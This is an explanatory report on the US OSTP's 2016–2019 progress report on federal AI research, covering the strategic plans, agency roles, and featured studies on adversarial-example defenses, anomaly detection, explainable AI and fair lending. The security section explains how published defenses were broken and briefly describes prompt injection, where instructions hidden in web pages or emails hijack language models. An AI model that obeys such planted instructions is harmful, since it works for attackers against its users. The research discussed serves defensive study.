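# The 2016–2019 Progress Report on US Federal AI Research and Development

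## Where the report came from and how it is arranged

The *2016–2019 Progress Report: Advancing Artificial Intelligence R&D* describes US federal research and development (R&D) in artificial intelligence. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, released it on 20 November 2019. The report is 40 pages long, according to Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019), and covers 23 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds*. In a press release reproduced in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), OSTP called it "the first periodic compilation of Federal AI R&D activities" in line with the national AI research strategy.

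OSTP compiled the report from examples of what the agencies had been funding, sorted under the eight headings of a national research plan. How much progress such a report can show depends on the plan's goals and who was expected to meet them.

### The 2016 Plan

On 3 May 2016, in the last year of the Obama administration, the White House announced a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI within the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body the president uses to coordinate science policy across the executive branch. Six weeks later the subcommittee asked the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, to write a research plan. NITRD formed a task force under Lynne Parker, who ran the AI division at the National Science Foundation (NSF), and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence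 agencies' research funder. The NSTC's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), or the 2016 Plan, came out that October.

The drafters started from the idea that the federal government should fund research that industry would not. They expected companies to keep spending more on AI but to underfund some important research because it is a public good, which benefits everyone but doesn't earn any single company enough to pay for it. On that basis they set out seven strategies and closed with two recommendations, one for a study of the AI research workforce and the other for an "implementation framework" to identify research opportunities and coordinate what the agencies spent on them. The NSTC noted in a footnote that several NITRD working groups touched on AI, but none had the specific job of coordinating it.

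### The refresh and the executive order

The Trump administration returned to the plan in 2018. In May it held a summit with industry and chartered a Select Committee on AI, made up of the government's most senior research officials. The committee first met in June. Two subcommittees that had already existed in 2016 took on new roles. The machine learning subcommittee became the Select Committee's operating arm, and the NITRD subcommittee was to set up the AI working group it had lacked. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) instead says the members established both subcommittees at the June meeting.

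In August 2018 the administration told the Select Committee to update the 2016 Plan. A public request for comments in September drew nearly 50 responses, and the agencies did their own reviews. The committee reviewed a summary of the responses at its second meeting, on 30 November. It also discussed "approaches to track the implementation of this Plan across the Federal Government", according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018). The machine learning subcommittee and NITRD's AI working group were assigned to draft the new plan and work out how to track it. This looks like the earliest trace of the progress report, a year before its release.

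Before the new plan was ready, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019. The order launched the American AI Initiative, a national AI strategy, and put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating it. Agencies that perform or fund AI research had to treat it as a priority, "as appropriate to their respective agencies' missions", and budget for it. They also had to report through NITRD twice a year. After each presidential budget request, they had to explain how they planned to prioritize AI. Within 90 days of Congress appropriating the money, they had to name the programs concerned and estimate the spending on each.

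Those duties concern plans and money. The executive order does not require agencies to report their research findings or call for a progress report. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gave the reason for writing one in *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), an annual report on the initiative. OSTP said that US policy was to keep a current research plan and track "the progress and implementation of that plan", and it presented the progress report as part of that tracking.

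### The eight strategies

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), or the 2019 Plan, followed in June, signed by Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy. Several respondents had endorsed each of the seven strategies and nobody had asked to drop any, so the drafters kept the 2016 text, with minor edits, and put their updates in shaded boxes above that text. They added an eighth strategy because many respondents wanted the government to work more closely with the private sector, where AI research was growing fast.

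In plain words, the eight strategies are:

1. Pay for long-term AI research, including risky work that may take ten years or more to be of use.
2. Learn how to build AI systems that work well with people and add to what people can do.
3. Study the ethical, legal and social effects of AI, and find technical ways to build those concerns into the systems.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Create good public datasets and test environments, and let researchers share them.
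6. Develop standards and benchmarks for measuring what AI systems do.
7. Find out what AI research workforce the country needs, and help train it.
8. Work with companies, universities and allied countries to speed up research and get its results into use.

The 2019 Plan numbers its eight strategies but does not rank them. It treats long-term research and human-AI collaboration as the areas in which the science advances, and the other six strategies as foundations for all AI research. The plan is about what research to fund. It does not cover regulation or recommend how anyone should govern or deploy AI.

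The drafters also added a sidebar under the long-term research strategy, listing programs that agencies had begun since 2016. These include NSF's joint funding with other agencies and with industry, a data science plan at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and AI Next, a multiyear campaign at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military. This short progress report appeared five months before the full one.

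### Who does what

The bodies in this story have similar names and overlapping members, and several of them have some claim to the progress report.

OSTP is a White House office that Congress created in 1976. Its director manages the NSTC, which works through committees and subcommittees of agency officials. The Select Committee is the senior group on AI. It advises the White House on research priorities that involve more than one agency, and it looks for partnerships with industry and universities and for ways to open federal data and computing power to researchers. In late 2018 its co-chairs were Kratsios and the directors of two agencies that fund AI research, France Córdova of NSF and Steven Walker of DARPA.

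The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI carries out the Select Committee's decisions. Its members, who lead AI work inside the agencies, write and maintain the national plan. NITRD's AI R&D Interagency Working Group, which NITRD dates to 2018, consists of the program managers and technical experts closest to the research. They help coordinate programs across agencies, and they report total federal spending on AI research in a supplement to the president's budget.

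The agencies, rather than any of these groups, do the research and hold the main budgets for it. Under the executive order, the head of each agency decides how much AI research is appropriate.

Sources differ on who issued the progress report. OSTP named itself in its press release. Edwards (2019) credited the NSTC in the trade press article *White House Issues Progress Report on Federal Investments to Push AI R&D*. The federal data catalogue lists NITRD's coordination office as the publisher of NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* (2019). All three can be right, since OSTP's director manages the NSTC, which includes NITRD's subcommittee.

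Henry Kautz, who by then held Parker's old post at NSF, forwarded the press release to his division's mailing list. He added that the division and its parent directorate "were deeply involved in creating this report", according to the copy at UC Davis. Parker had co-led the drafting of the 2016 plan while heading the division, and three years later the same division helped to write up the progress made under it. NSF grants also funded some of the featured results. This is normal for government reporting, and the people who fund research usually know it best, but it makes the progress report a self-assessment, which is a reason to treat its praise with caution.

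### Shared priorities, no assignments

Neither version of the plan assigns research topics to particular agencies. The NSTC explained in 2016 that the plan sets objectives for the executive branch as a whole, and that each agency pursues what suits its mission, legal powers and budget, so that the combined portfolio fits the plan. Kratsios repeated the point in his letter introducing the 2019 Plan. The White House said on its AI website that agencies take the priorities into account when they draw up their budgets.

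There are decent reasons for a loose arrangement. The NIH and DARPA have different jobs, and a central office that assigned research topics to both would probably do it badly. Long-term research also doesn't keep to a timetable. But the looseness makes progress harder to report. For example, Strategy 4 of the 2019 Plan is to learn more about how to design reliable and safe AI systems. No agency has to reach a certain point by a certain year, so no agency can fall behind. Any sound research on the subject counts as carrying out the strategy, including a study that mainly finds that existing protections do not work.

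The 2016 Plan set no measurable targets, so progress against it can mean that agencies did relevant work under each heading, but not that they completed a known share of a goal. The Plan had a more demanding aim, which was to provide a framework for identifying gaps in AI science and tracking the spending meant to fill them, and it said that "detailed roadmaps" should follow. With those roadmaps, OSTP could have gone through the gaps one at a time and told readers which were still open.

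OSTP chose a lighter form for the report. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, OSTP describes the entries as "highlights that are responsive to and well-aligned with" the plan and says they offer "a glimpse" of how federal research advances the field. OSTP was candid about choosing entries that fit the plan, but this selection left no obvious place for research that failed or for the strategy's unanswered questions.

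The progress report covers work going back to 2016, but the eight-part scheme it follows was only five months old when it appeared. This hardly matters for seven of the headings, which agencies had known since October 2016. The eighth, on partnerships, was new, so a partnership that an agency formed in 2017 may be a good example of what that strategy recommends but can't have been a response to it. OSTP's press release also blurs the history by presenting the advances as delivering on "the Trump Administration's AI R&D national strategy", although most of that strategy's text came from the Obama administration.

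### Arrangement and key messages

OSTP organized NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* by strategy, then by sector of the economy, then by what each agency contributed, according to the accompanying summary. Sidebars highlight individual results that, in OSTP's judgment, advanced the state of the field. Someone interested in farming can go to the sector pages, and someone who follows one department can look it up at the back. The arrangement is less helpful for calculating totals, because the same program can belong under a strategy, a sector and an agency.

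The report also lists very different kinds of entries together. Among the highlights for long-term research, Edwards includes an NIH algorithm that detects an age-related eye disease, the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI to help first responders, and DARPA's AI Next campaign. Researchers had built the eye-disease algorithm, whereas AI Next was a funding commitment, 14 months old at the time. OSTP had already reported AI Next as news from the Select Committee's meeting in November 2018, the 2019 Plan listed it in a sidebar, and OSTP cited it again in its annual report of February 2020. Launching a large campaign is a real step for a funding agency, but only later results could show whether the science had advanced.

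OSTP drew three key messages from all this. One is that the government is investing in a considerable "breadth and depth" of AI ideas. A list drawn from 23 agencies supports the claim of breadth, but depth is harder to judge from highlights. Another is that the country benefits from having many agencies invest, each from the viewpoint of its own mission. The list shows many agencies at work, from agriculture to defense, but it can't show that spreading the work this way is better than concentrating it, because it includes no comparison with another arrangement.

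The report's boldest message is that federal investments "have generated impactful breakthroughs that are revolutionizing our society for the better". OSTP repeated it almost word for word in its annual report three months later, adding "It is clear that" at the start. A count of programs can't support so large a claim, which depends on the particular results described in the sidebars and on how well they hold up.

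## Security: the study that broke published defenses

Strategy 4 of the 2019 Plan covers more than keeping attackers out of AI systems. The National Science and Technology Council set out five aims under it:

- Explainability and transparency: building systems that can give users the reasons for their results. Doctors, for instance, need reasons to justify a diagnosis.
- Trust: building accurate, reliable systems that people can audit and take back control of, and training operators to know a system's limits.
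- Verification and validation: checking that a system meets its formal specification (verification) and that it meets the user's actual needs (validation). A system can pass the first check and fail the second if someone wrote the wrong specification.
- Security against attacks: protecting systems from people who corrupt the training data, modify the algorithm or subtly alter an object so that the system misidentifies it.
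- Long-term safety and value alignment: making sure that a system able to rewrite its own software keeps to its designers' goals. The drafters wanted research on monitoring such systems, confining them during evaluation and getting them to infer what their users value.

The 2019 update reported that much of what researchers had learned about AI security since 2016 had "helped identify new problems", and that technical solutions "remain elusive". An adversarial example can make a system act incorrectly, poisoned training data can make it learn the wrong thing, and a model inversion attack can make it reveal information it shouldn't.

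### The featured study

Federal Times describes two security entries in the progress report. The main one is an NSF-funded project in which researchers attacked various neural network defenses and got through several times. OSTP wrote that the researchers had shown "the ease with which apparently strong defenses can be defeated", and that "AI security will be a long-lasting problem".

Federal Times does not name the study, but it is probably *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, of MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. NSF paid for part of that work, which tested nine defenses of several kinds. The paper also won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference, according to Dark Reading's *David Wagner*, so it would be a natural choice for a list of highlights. This match is an inference, and OSTP could have meant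 Carlini and Wagner's earlier *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which defeated ten methods for spotting adversarial examples and offers much the same lesson.

### How a defense can look strong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an AI model misclassifies it. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with visual alterations that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would have recognized it easily. In 2018 MIT students 3D-printed a toy turtle that Google's image recognition service consistently classified as a rifle from different angles, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

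Formally, an altered copy *x′* of an image *x* is an adversarial example if the distance between the two is small and the classifier gives *x′* a label other than the true label of *x*. Researchers have to choose how to measure that distance. In most of their tests, Athalye and colleagues let each color value in the image change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256, which people generally can't see.

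Attackers find such images with the same mathematics used to train the network. During training, a program calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal settings would affect its error, then adjusts the settings to reduce the error. These rates of change make up the gradient. An attacker can calculate the gradient for the image's pixels instead and adjust them to increase the error, repeating the process many times.

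Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value before the classifier receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the attacker's program can't use it to find images that fool the classifier. The attack fails, and the defender reports a robust system. But those images may still exist, just as close to the original as before. The defense has only made them harder to find, an effect Athalye and colleagues call "obfuscated gradients".

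Rounding is one way to cause it. Other defenses change the picture at random before classifying it, so a slope calculated for one random draw is wrong for the next. Others pass the picture through so many rounds of computation that the slopes shrink to nothing or grow too large to use. In each case the researchers recovered a rough but usable signal. For the random defenses, they averaged over many draws, a method Athalye had helped develop for the turtle, which had to fool the classifier from many viewpoints.

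### What happened to the nine defenses

The researchers studied defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. They chose the nine whose designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that they would hold even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set on the attacker.

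The table shows the share of attacked images that the classifier still got right under four of the defenses. The tests used different image collections and limits, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defense | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values in coarse steps, plus training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the picture, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
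| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the picture closer to what typical images look like | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defense had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". For the coarse-step defense, the published results contained a warning. An attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who can't see inside it, but the designers' full-knowledge attack left the classifier with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on a different model cut it to 67%. That is a sign that the full-knowledge attack's search had got stuck. Athalye and colleagues list several other such signs that designers can check for.

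The researchers only partly broke one defense. It used a network trained to generate images of handwritten digits, and redrew each picture as something the network could have produced. In theory the researchers could defeat it every time, but the redrawing was imperfect, which kept their best attack from working in practice. A second attack worked 45% of the time.

The two defenses that did not depend on hidden gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Their designers' claims held up but were modest. The better of the two was the most successful defense in the group, but it classified only 47% of attacked images correctly on a standard set of small pictures, where an undefended model gets 95% of unaltered images right. It was also hard to apply to larger image collections and gave only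 limited protection when the attacker used a different measure of how small a change was.

None of this proves that a defense is impossible. The researchers left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one whose designers claimed only that it would stop attackers without inside knowledge. They also point out that breaking a defense is easier than showing that no attack can succeed, since one working attack is enough to break it. Their results do show that the usual evidence for a defense, a failed attack by the people who built it, was much weaker than it appeared. They asked future designers to state exactly what an attacker may know and do, and then to try to break the finished defense with an attack designed for it.

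The study was a real advance, and OSTP deserves credit for featuring it, though it fits less well with the progress report's message about breakthroughs. Public money paid for the finding that several defenses did not work, which is valuable mainly because someone might otherwise have relied on them.

### Whether the problem lasted

DARPA had reached a similar view before the progress report came out. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's description of a new program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which said that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" and that good defenses might be much harder to develop than new attacks. GARD aimed to replace defenses against specific, predefined attacks with broader ones. The 2019 Plan lists the program under Strategy 4. It is less clear whether the progress report includes it,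 since the Federal Times and MeriTalk accounts of the report each mention a DARPA program but not GARD. Bruce Draper, who took over GARD from its founder, told Communications of the ACM that "there may be no silver bullet" and that he wanted at least to make AI systems very difficult to fool.

OSTP's forecast has held up well. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that even the "toy" problem of small changes to an image remained largely unsolved after a decade of work. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 study, so the two are not fully independent. But the 2025 paper's reasons for expecting the problem to get worse don't depend on who wrote it.

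Rando and colleagues argue that clear results are much harder to get for large language models than for image classifiers. The main difficulty is that language models have no equivalent of the small pixel change. An image classifier has a right answer for each picture, and researchers can limit how far an attacker may alter the picture. A language model accepts any text, and "harmful" output has no formal definition. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat. The 2018 researchers, by contrast, could report that a defense kept 47% accuracy under a stated limit, and anyone with the code could check.

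Reports from 2026 describe a similar problem with language models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The security nonprofit OWASP still ranks this as the most dangerous threat to language models (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In an article from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency's Apostol Vassilev attributes the problem to the practically limitless ways human language lets attackers hide their intent. He proposes making such attacks far more difficult, without expecting to rule them out, which is close to what Draper hoped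 for with images.

Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that in one case it made AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. Similarly, in the 2018 study, the coarse-step defense included training against a weak attack but had only 30% accuracy against a strong one, compared with 47% for ordinary adversarial training.

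OSTP should not get too much credit for foresight, because its forecast was a safe one given what DARPA had already written. Also, although the weakness has lasted, recorded incidents of prompt injection have been limited, according to Coker's headline.

### False alarms at the Energy Department

The other security entry that Federal Times describes is about using AI for protection. The Department of Energy developed a better system for anomaly detection, which means learning what normal activity looks like and raising an alert when something departs from it. According to OSTP, earlier approaches had "prohibitively high false alarm rates" and typically used only a small fraction of the available data. The department's researchers used more sensor data and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error.

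Anomaly detection is attractive because it could catch new attacks, whereas older tools look for the signatures of known ones. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) give this reason in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, a paper from the department's Oak Ridge laboratory and the University of Nebraska on choosing when a detector should raise an alert. The difficulty is that real attacks are rare.

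Some invented numbers show why this matters. Say a network records a million events a day, of which 10 belong to attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events, which sounds good. The share of alerts that are real is

real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alarms) = 9 ÷ (9 + 10,000),

or about 1 in 1,100. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the staff need more than 800 hours to get through one day's alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% is a tenfold improvement, but still leaves about 1,000 false alarms a day and one real alert in 112. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 110,000.

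The staff could instead raise the threshold so that only very unusual events set off an alert. They would then miss more attacks, particularly those by intruders who take care to look normal.

In a technical report on intrusion detection, the company Net Squared (2007) made the general point that a manager can't predict a detector's performance from error rates alone, because it also depends on how common attacks are. Federal Times gives neither the error rates nor the frequency of attacks for the Energy Department's system. Cutting false alarms from 1% to either 0.1% or 0.001% would be progress, but only the larger cut would make the detector in this example practical. In a conference paper from Oak Ridge on energy grids, Ferragut, Laska and colleagues called anomaly detection in cybersecurity "a difficult, open problem", with false alerts among its special challenges. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity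 Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) evaluates this kind of detection with data from an Argonne National Laboratory facility that imitates a sodium-cooled reactor without the radioactive material.

The entry fits Strategy 4 only loosely, since the strategy is mainly about making AI itself safe, and here AI protects something else. But the 2019 Plan mentions the need for very low error rates when a system handles large volumes of data. A detector is also a machine learning model, so an intruder may try to fool it. The plan lists such evasion among the well-known attacks, but Draper told Communications of the ACM that it was still an open question whether deception was as much of an issue for network security AI as for AI that relies on images or sound.

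### Aims without a documented entry

The entries that Federal Times describes cover the five aims unevenly. The NSF study and, more loosely, the Energy Department's detector address security against attacks. DARPA's explainable AI program addresses explainability, and Federal Times also connects it with trust. Nothing in the account concerns verification and validation. The NSF study comes closest, because the researchers tested whether published claims were true, but verification in the plan's sense means establishing that a system meets a formal specification. Athalye and colleagues excluded the two defenses with mathematical guarantees, which were nearer to that aim.

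The accounts by Federal Times and MeriTalk don't mention long-term safety and value alignment, and neither does the summary that NITRD published with the progress report. This by itself is weak evidence that no agency funded research on the subject, because all three are short and the progress report itself covered only a selection of the research.

Two other government lists make it less likely that the gap is a coincidence. In the 2019 Plan, the National Science and Technology Council listed recent agency efforts in a sidebar to Strategy 4. The sidebar names GARD, two AI security programs at the intelligence agencies' research funder, federal guidance on automated vehicles, and a Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". None of these is a research program on self-modifying systems or on how a system could learn human values.

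In late 2020 the White House described its work on "robust and safe AI" on its website, where the only research it cited was on countering adversarial attacks. The description mentions attacks that "exploit flaws in AI system goals", but the plan raises a different concern, that a system could pursue the wrong goal without any attacker because people find it hard to translate what they want into instructions for a computer.

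A likely reason is that the other security problems were easier to act on. In 2019 an agency could point to an image classifier that someone might fool, but the plan said only that AI systems "may eventually become capable" of improving themselves.

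## Explanation and fairness: two research examples and a press criticism

An image classifier normally gives a label and a probability, such as "cat, 93%", without explaining either. DARPA wanted systems that could also give reasons. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described the intended user as someone who has to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation.

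OSTP illustrated the program with an example in which, according to Federal Times, DARPA showed a system a picture. The system identified a downy woodpecker and explained that "it is a black and white bird with a red spot on its crown". A second neural network, "tied to and co-trained with" the image classifier, generated such sentences on the fly, and OSTP stressed that they were not "canned responses".

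The example is older than the program. *Generating Visual Explanations*, a 2016 paper by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, contains the same description of the same species. DARPA cited that paper as earlier work in its August 2016 call and launched the program in May 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* by Gunning and Aha. The full woodpecker sentence then appears in the program manager's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017).

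DARPA can still claim some credit for the result. It helped pay for the 2016 paper and later chose one of the paper's co-authors, Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, to lead one of the explainable AI program's 11 development teams. But the woodpecker example shows where the program started, so it is weak evidence of what the program achieved.

### How the system produces a sentence

Hendricks and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five descriptions of each photograph written by people. Their classifier, already trained on the bird photos, names the right species 84% of the time. Just before choosing a species, it reduces the photo to 8,192 numbers that represent visual features.

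The sentence network takes in those numbers and the name of the species the classifier chose. It then builds a sentence one word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far, and picks one according to those probabilities.

A good sentence has to fit the photo, so the network learns to predict the words people used to describe it. This isn't enough, because people write things like "This is a white bird with grey wings", which is true of many species. The researchers therefore added a reward for sentences that give the species away. A separate text classifier receives the sentence without the photo, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the correct species. Training minimizes

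*L* − λ · E[*p*(*C* | *w*)],

where *L* is the error in predicting people's words, *C* is the correct species, *w* is a sentence the network has generated, E is the average over such sentences, and λ sets how much the reward counts. Because the network picks its words at random, the training program can't calculate a slope through that choice. It gets around this by making each generated sentence more likely in proportion to its reward.

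The reward had the intended effect. The text classifier could name the species from 59% of the network's sentences, compared with 22% for an ordinary captioning network. But the network had been trained on this measure, so the result is not an independent test. The researchers also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photos. The full version ranked best, with an average of 2.78, but random ranking would have averaged 3, so the preference was slight.

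OSTP's description differs from the paper in two ways. First, the researchers trained the classifier before the sentence network, so "co-trained" is loose, unless OSTP had a later version in mind. Second, the sentence network generates only the description. The system adds the opening words, "This is a downy woodpecker because", so the word that makes the description look like a reason is preset.

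### Whether the sentence gives the classifier's reasons

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" would be introspection, while "because it has red eyes" would be justification. They attempted only justification, which they thought more useful to people who know little about computer vision. DARPA similarly described the method as training a network to generate explanations "without explicitly identifying" the features the original network used.

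So the woodpecker sentence is a plausible description, but it is not evidence that the classifier relied on the red spot. The classifier could have learned that people usually photograph downy woodpeckers on tree trunks, and be responding to the bark. The sentence network would probably still mention the red spot, because people who describe a bird write about its feathers. A researcher could check by painting out the spot and seeing whether the classifier changed its answer. The paper's tests instead measured how well the sentences fitted the photo and the species.

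One experiment in the paper shows how much the sentence depends on the label. The researchers gave the sentence network the wrong species for some photos. When they labeled a cliff swallow or a Baltimore oriole as a painted bunting, a brightly colored bird, the network described colors that were not in the photo. The photo still had some influence, since the colors the network gave the oriole were fairly close to the real ones.

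When the classifier makes a mistake, the sentence may therefore describe the bird it wrongly named. An attentive user could notice that the bird in the photo has no red belly and reject the label, which supports OSTP's view that explanations help people "spot and correct errors". But a user in a hurry might find the wrong label more convincing because of the explanation. Such a mistake matters little with birds, but it would matter more in telling enemy soldiers from civilians, a task Federal Times suggested the same technology might help with.

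DARPA planned to test whether explanations help users. Gunning and Aha wrote that researchers have to judge an explanation by its effect on users. The program's evaluations were to compare users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none, and users of an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The measures included how well people did their task, whether they could predict the system's behavior, and whether they trusted it when they should.

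Asking users to predict the system's behavior is a good way to catch a misleading explanation. Someone who took the woodpecker sentence as the classifier's rule would expect the classifier to have trouble with a downy woodpecker that has no red spot. Given a photo of such a bird, the system in the 2016 paper mentioned a black and white striped head instead.

The first formal evaluations took place in the fall of 2018, and the teams presented the results that winter, well before the progress report came out. By then the Berkeley team was also working on introspective explanations. Federal Times doesn't mention the results, which would have been better evidence of progress than a single sentence about a bird. The program ended in 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

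### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

On fairness, OSTP featured an NSF-funded study that, like the one on adversarial examples, is mainly a warning. Federal Times quotes OSTP as writing that rules meant to make algorithms fair "in general do not promote improvement in well-being over time" and sometimes do harm. The study is very probably *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), because OSTP's wording closely follows its abstract and an NSF fellowship supported it.

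Liu and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to people whose credit scores are above some threshold. Borrowers who repay see their scores go up, and those who default see them go down. The researchers compare three policies:

- Maximum profit: the bank makes every loan that it expects to make money on.
- Demographic parity: the bank must lend to the same share of people in each of two groups.
- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the bank must lend to the same share in each group.

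In their simulations, repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. For someone whose chance of repaying is *p*, the average change is

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150.

An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying therefore loses 37.5 credit score points on average by getting the loan. If the chance of repaying is below two thirds, a loan lowers the applicant's score on average.

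In one simulation, a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. A bank that only wants profit will therefore lend only to people who can expect to gain from the loan. It will also turn away people whose chance of repayment is between two thirds and 80%, who would gain on average but lose the bank money. A fairness rule that gets these people loans helps them on average, but a rule that pushes lending below two thirds starts to harm borrowers.

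In an invented example, the disadvantaged group has 100 people. Of these, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Loans made | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −3 |

A profit-seeking bank stops at 20 loans. Raising the number to 40 helps the group. At 60 the group still gains, but less than it would have with no fairness rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 80 the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

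Demographic parity can push lending that far when the disadvantaged group is small. The bank has to lend to the same share of each group, and it picks a share that suits the larger group because most of its profit depends on that group.

The researchers ran the simulations on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. Demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Neither equal opportunity nor profit-seeking lowered the group's average in either case. However, Liu and colleagues prove that under other conditions equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans, or to fewer than a profit-seeking bank would make.

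OSTP's summary, that fairness rules "in general do not promote improvement", is accurate but easy to misread. The paper's claim is that the rules don't always work, not that they usually fail. Both can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the scores and on what defaults cost.

The study also has limits that matter for a claim about "well-being". The credit scores and default rates came from real people, but the researchers chose the 75 and 150 points and followed the effects for only one round of lending. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone is doing. In the model, a person refused a loan loses nothing, though missing a loan for a car or a training course could matter a lot. The researchers point out that the case for fairness rules gets stronger if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays. They suggest that a bank could aim directly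 at raising the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit, but this requires a good prediction of how loans affect people.

More recent work on the same credit data is more encouraging. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked whether a fairer policy can also be better for the lender. A loan to an applicant just below the bank's 80% line carries a small expected loss. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan to them has an expected profit. If they default, the bank turns them down next time and loses nothing more. Repeat business can therefore make up for the expected loss on the first loan.

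In simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, when the lender counted only the results of loans it actually made, giving fairness a small weight was a poor choice because some fairer policy did at least as well on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on one. They also give a general formula for the borrower's break-even chance, which is the points lost in a default divided by the sum of the points lost and gained. With the 2018 figures this is 150 ÷ 225, or two thirds again.

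They also warn that a lender that judges itself by the accuracy of its predictions can appear to gain when borrowers default, because people whose scores have dropped are easier to classify as bad risks. The two papers are compatible because modestly looser lending can help both sides, but lending far below the borrower's break-even point can hurt the people the rule was supposed to protect.

### The criticism that the report says little about bias

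Federal Times called the progress report "a glowing evaluation" that gave little detail about what agencies were doing to make AI fairer. Its main example was the Department of Homeland Security. OSTP wrote that the department was "applying and extending" its existing tools and frameworks so that AI would not "unfairly or illegally disadvantage individuals", and that its science and technology directorate had identified bias and fairness as "priority issues". Federal Times complained that OSTP did not explain how the department had applied those frameworks, whether they had worked or how the priority had affected its research.

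The complaint is fair, because calling something a priority is not a research result. A useful entry could have named one system and one test, such as whether the system's error rate differed between groups, and reported what the department changed. OSTP was similarly brief elsewhere, noting that "a number of" agencies had started programs on the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.

Federal Times was more favorable to DARPA, saying its explainable AI program "could enhance fairness". It might, but a system like the woodpecker one would be poorly suited to that purpose. For example, a lending system could reject people because of their ZIP code while a second network, trained on reasons written by loan officers, produces a sentence about low income. The applicant would get a plausible reason, and the bias would be harder to find. Even a truthful explanation of one decision wouldn't show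 how the lending policy affects a group over several years, which is the problem Liu and colleagues studied.

OSTP has a partial defense. MeriTalk reported that OSTP described the entries as "highlights" that offer "a glimpse" of federal work, and NITRD called the sidebar examples "illustrative". A selection need not list every fairness project, and OSTP did mention that NSF was funding several others, including work on techniques to reduce bias.

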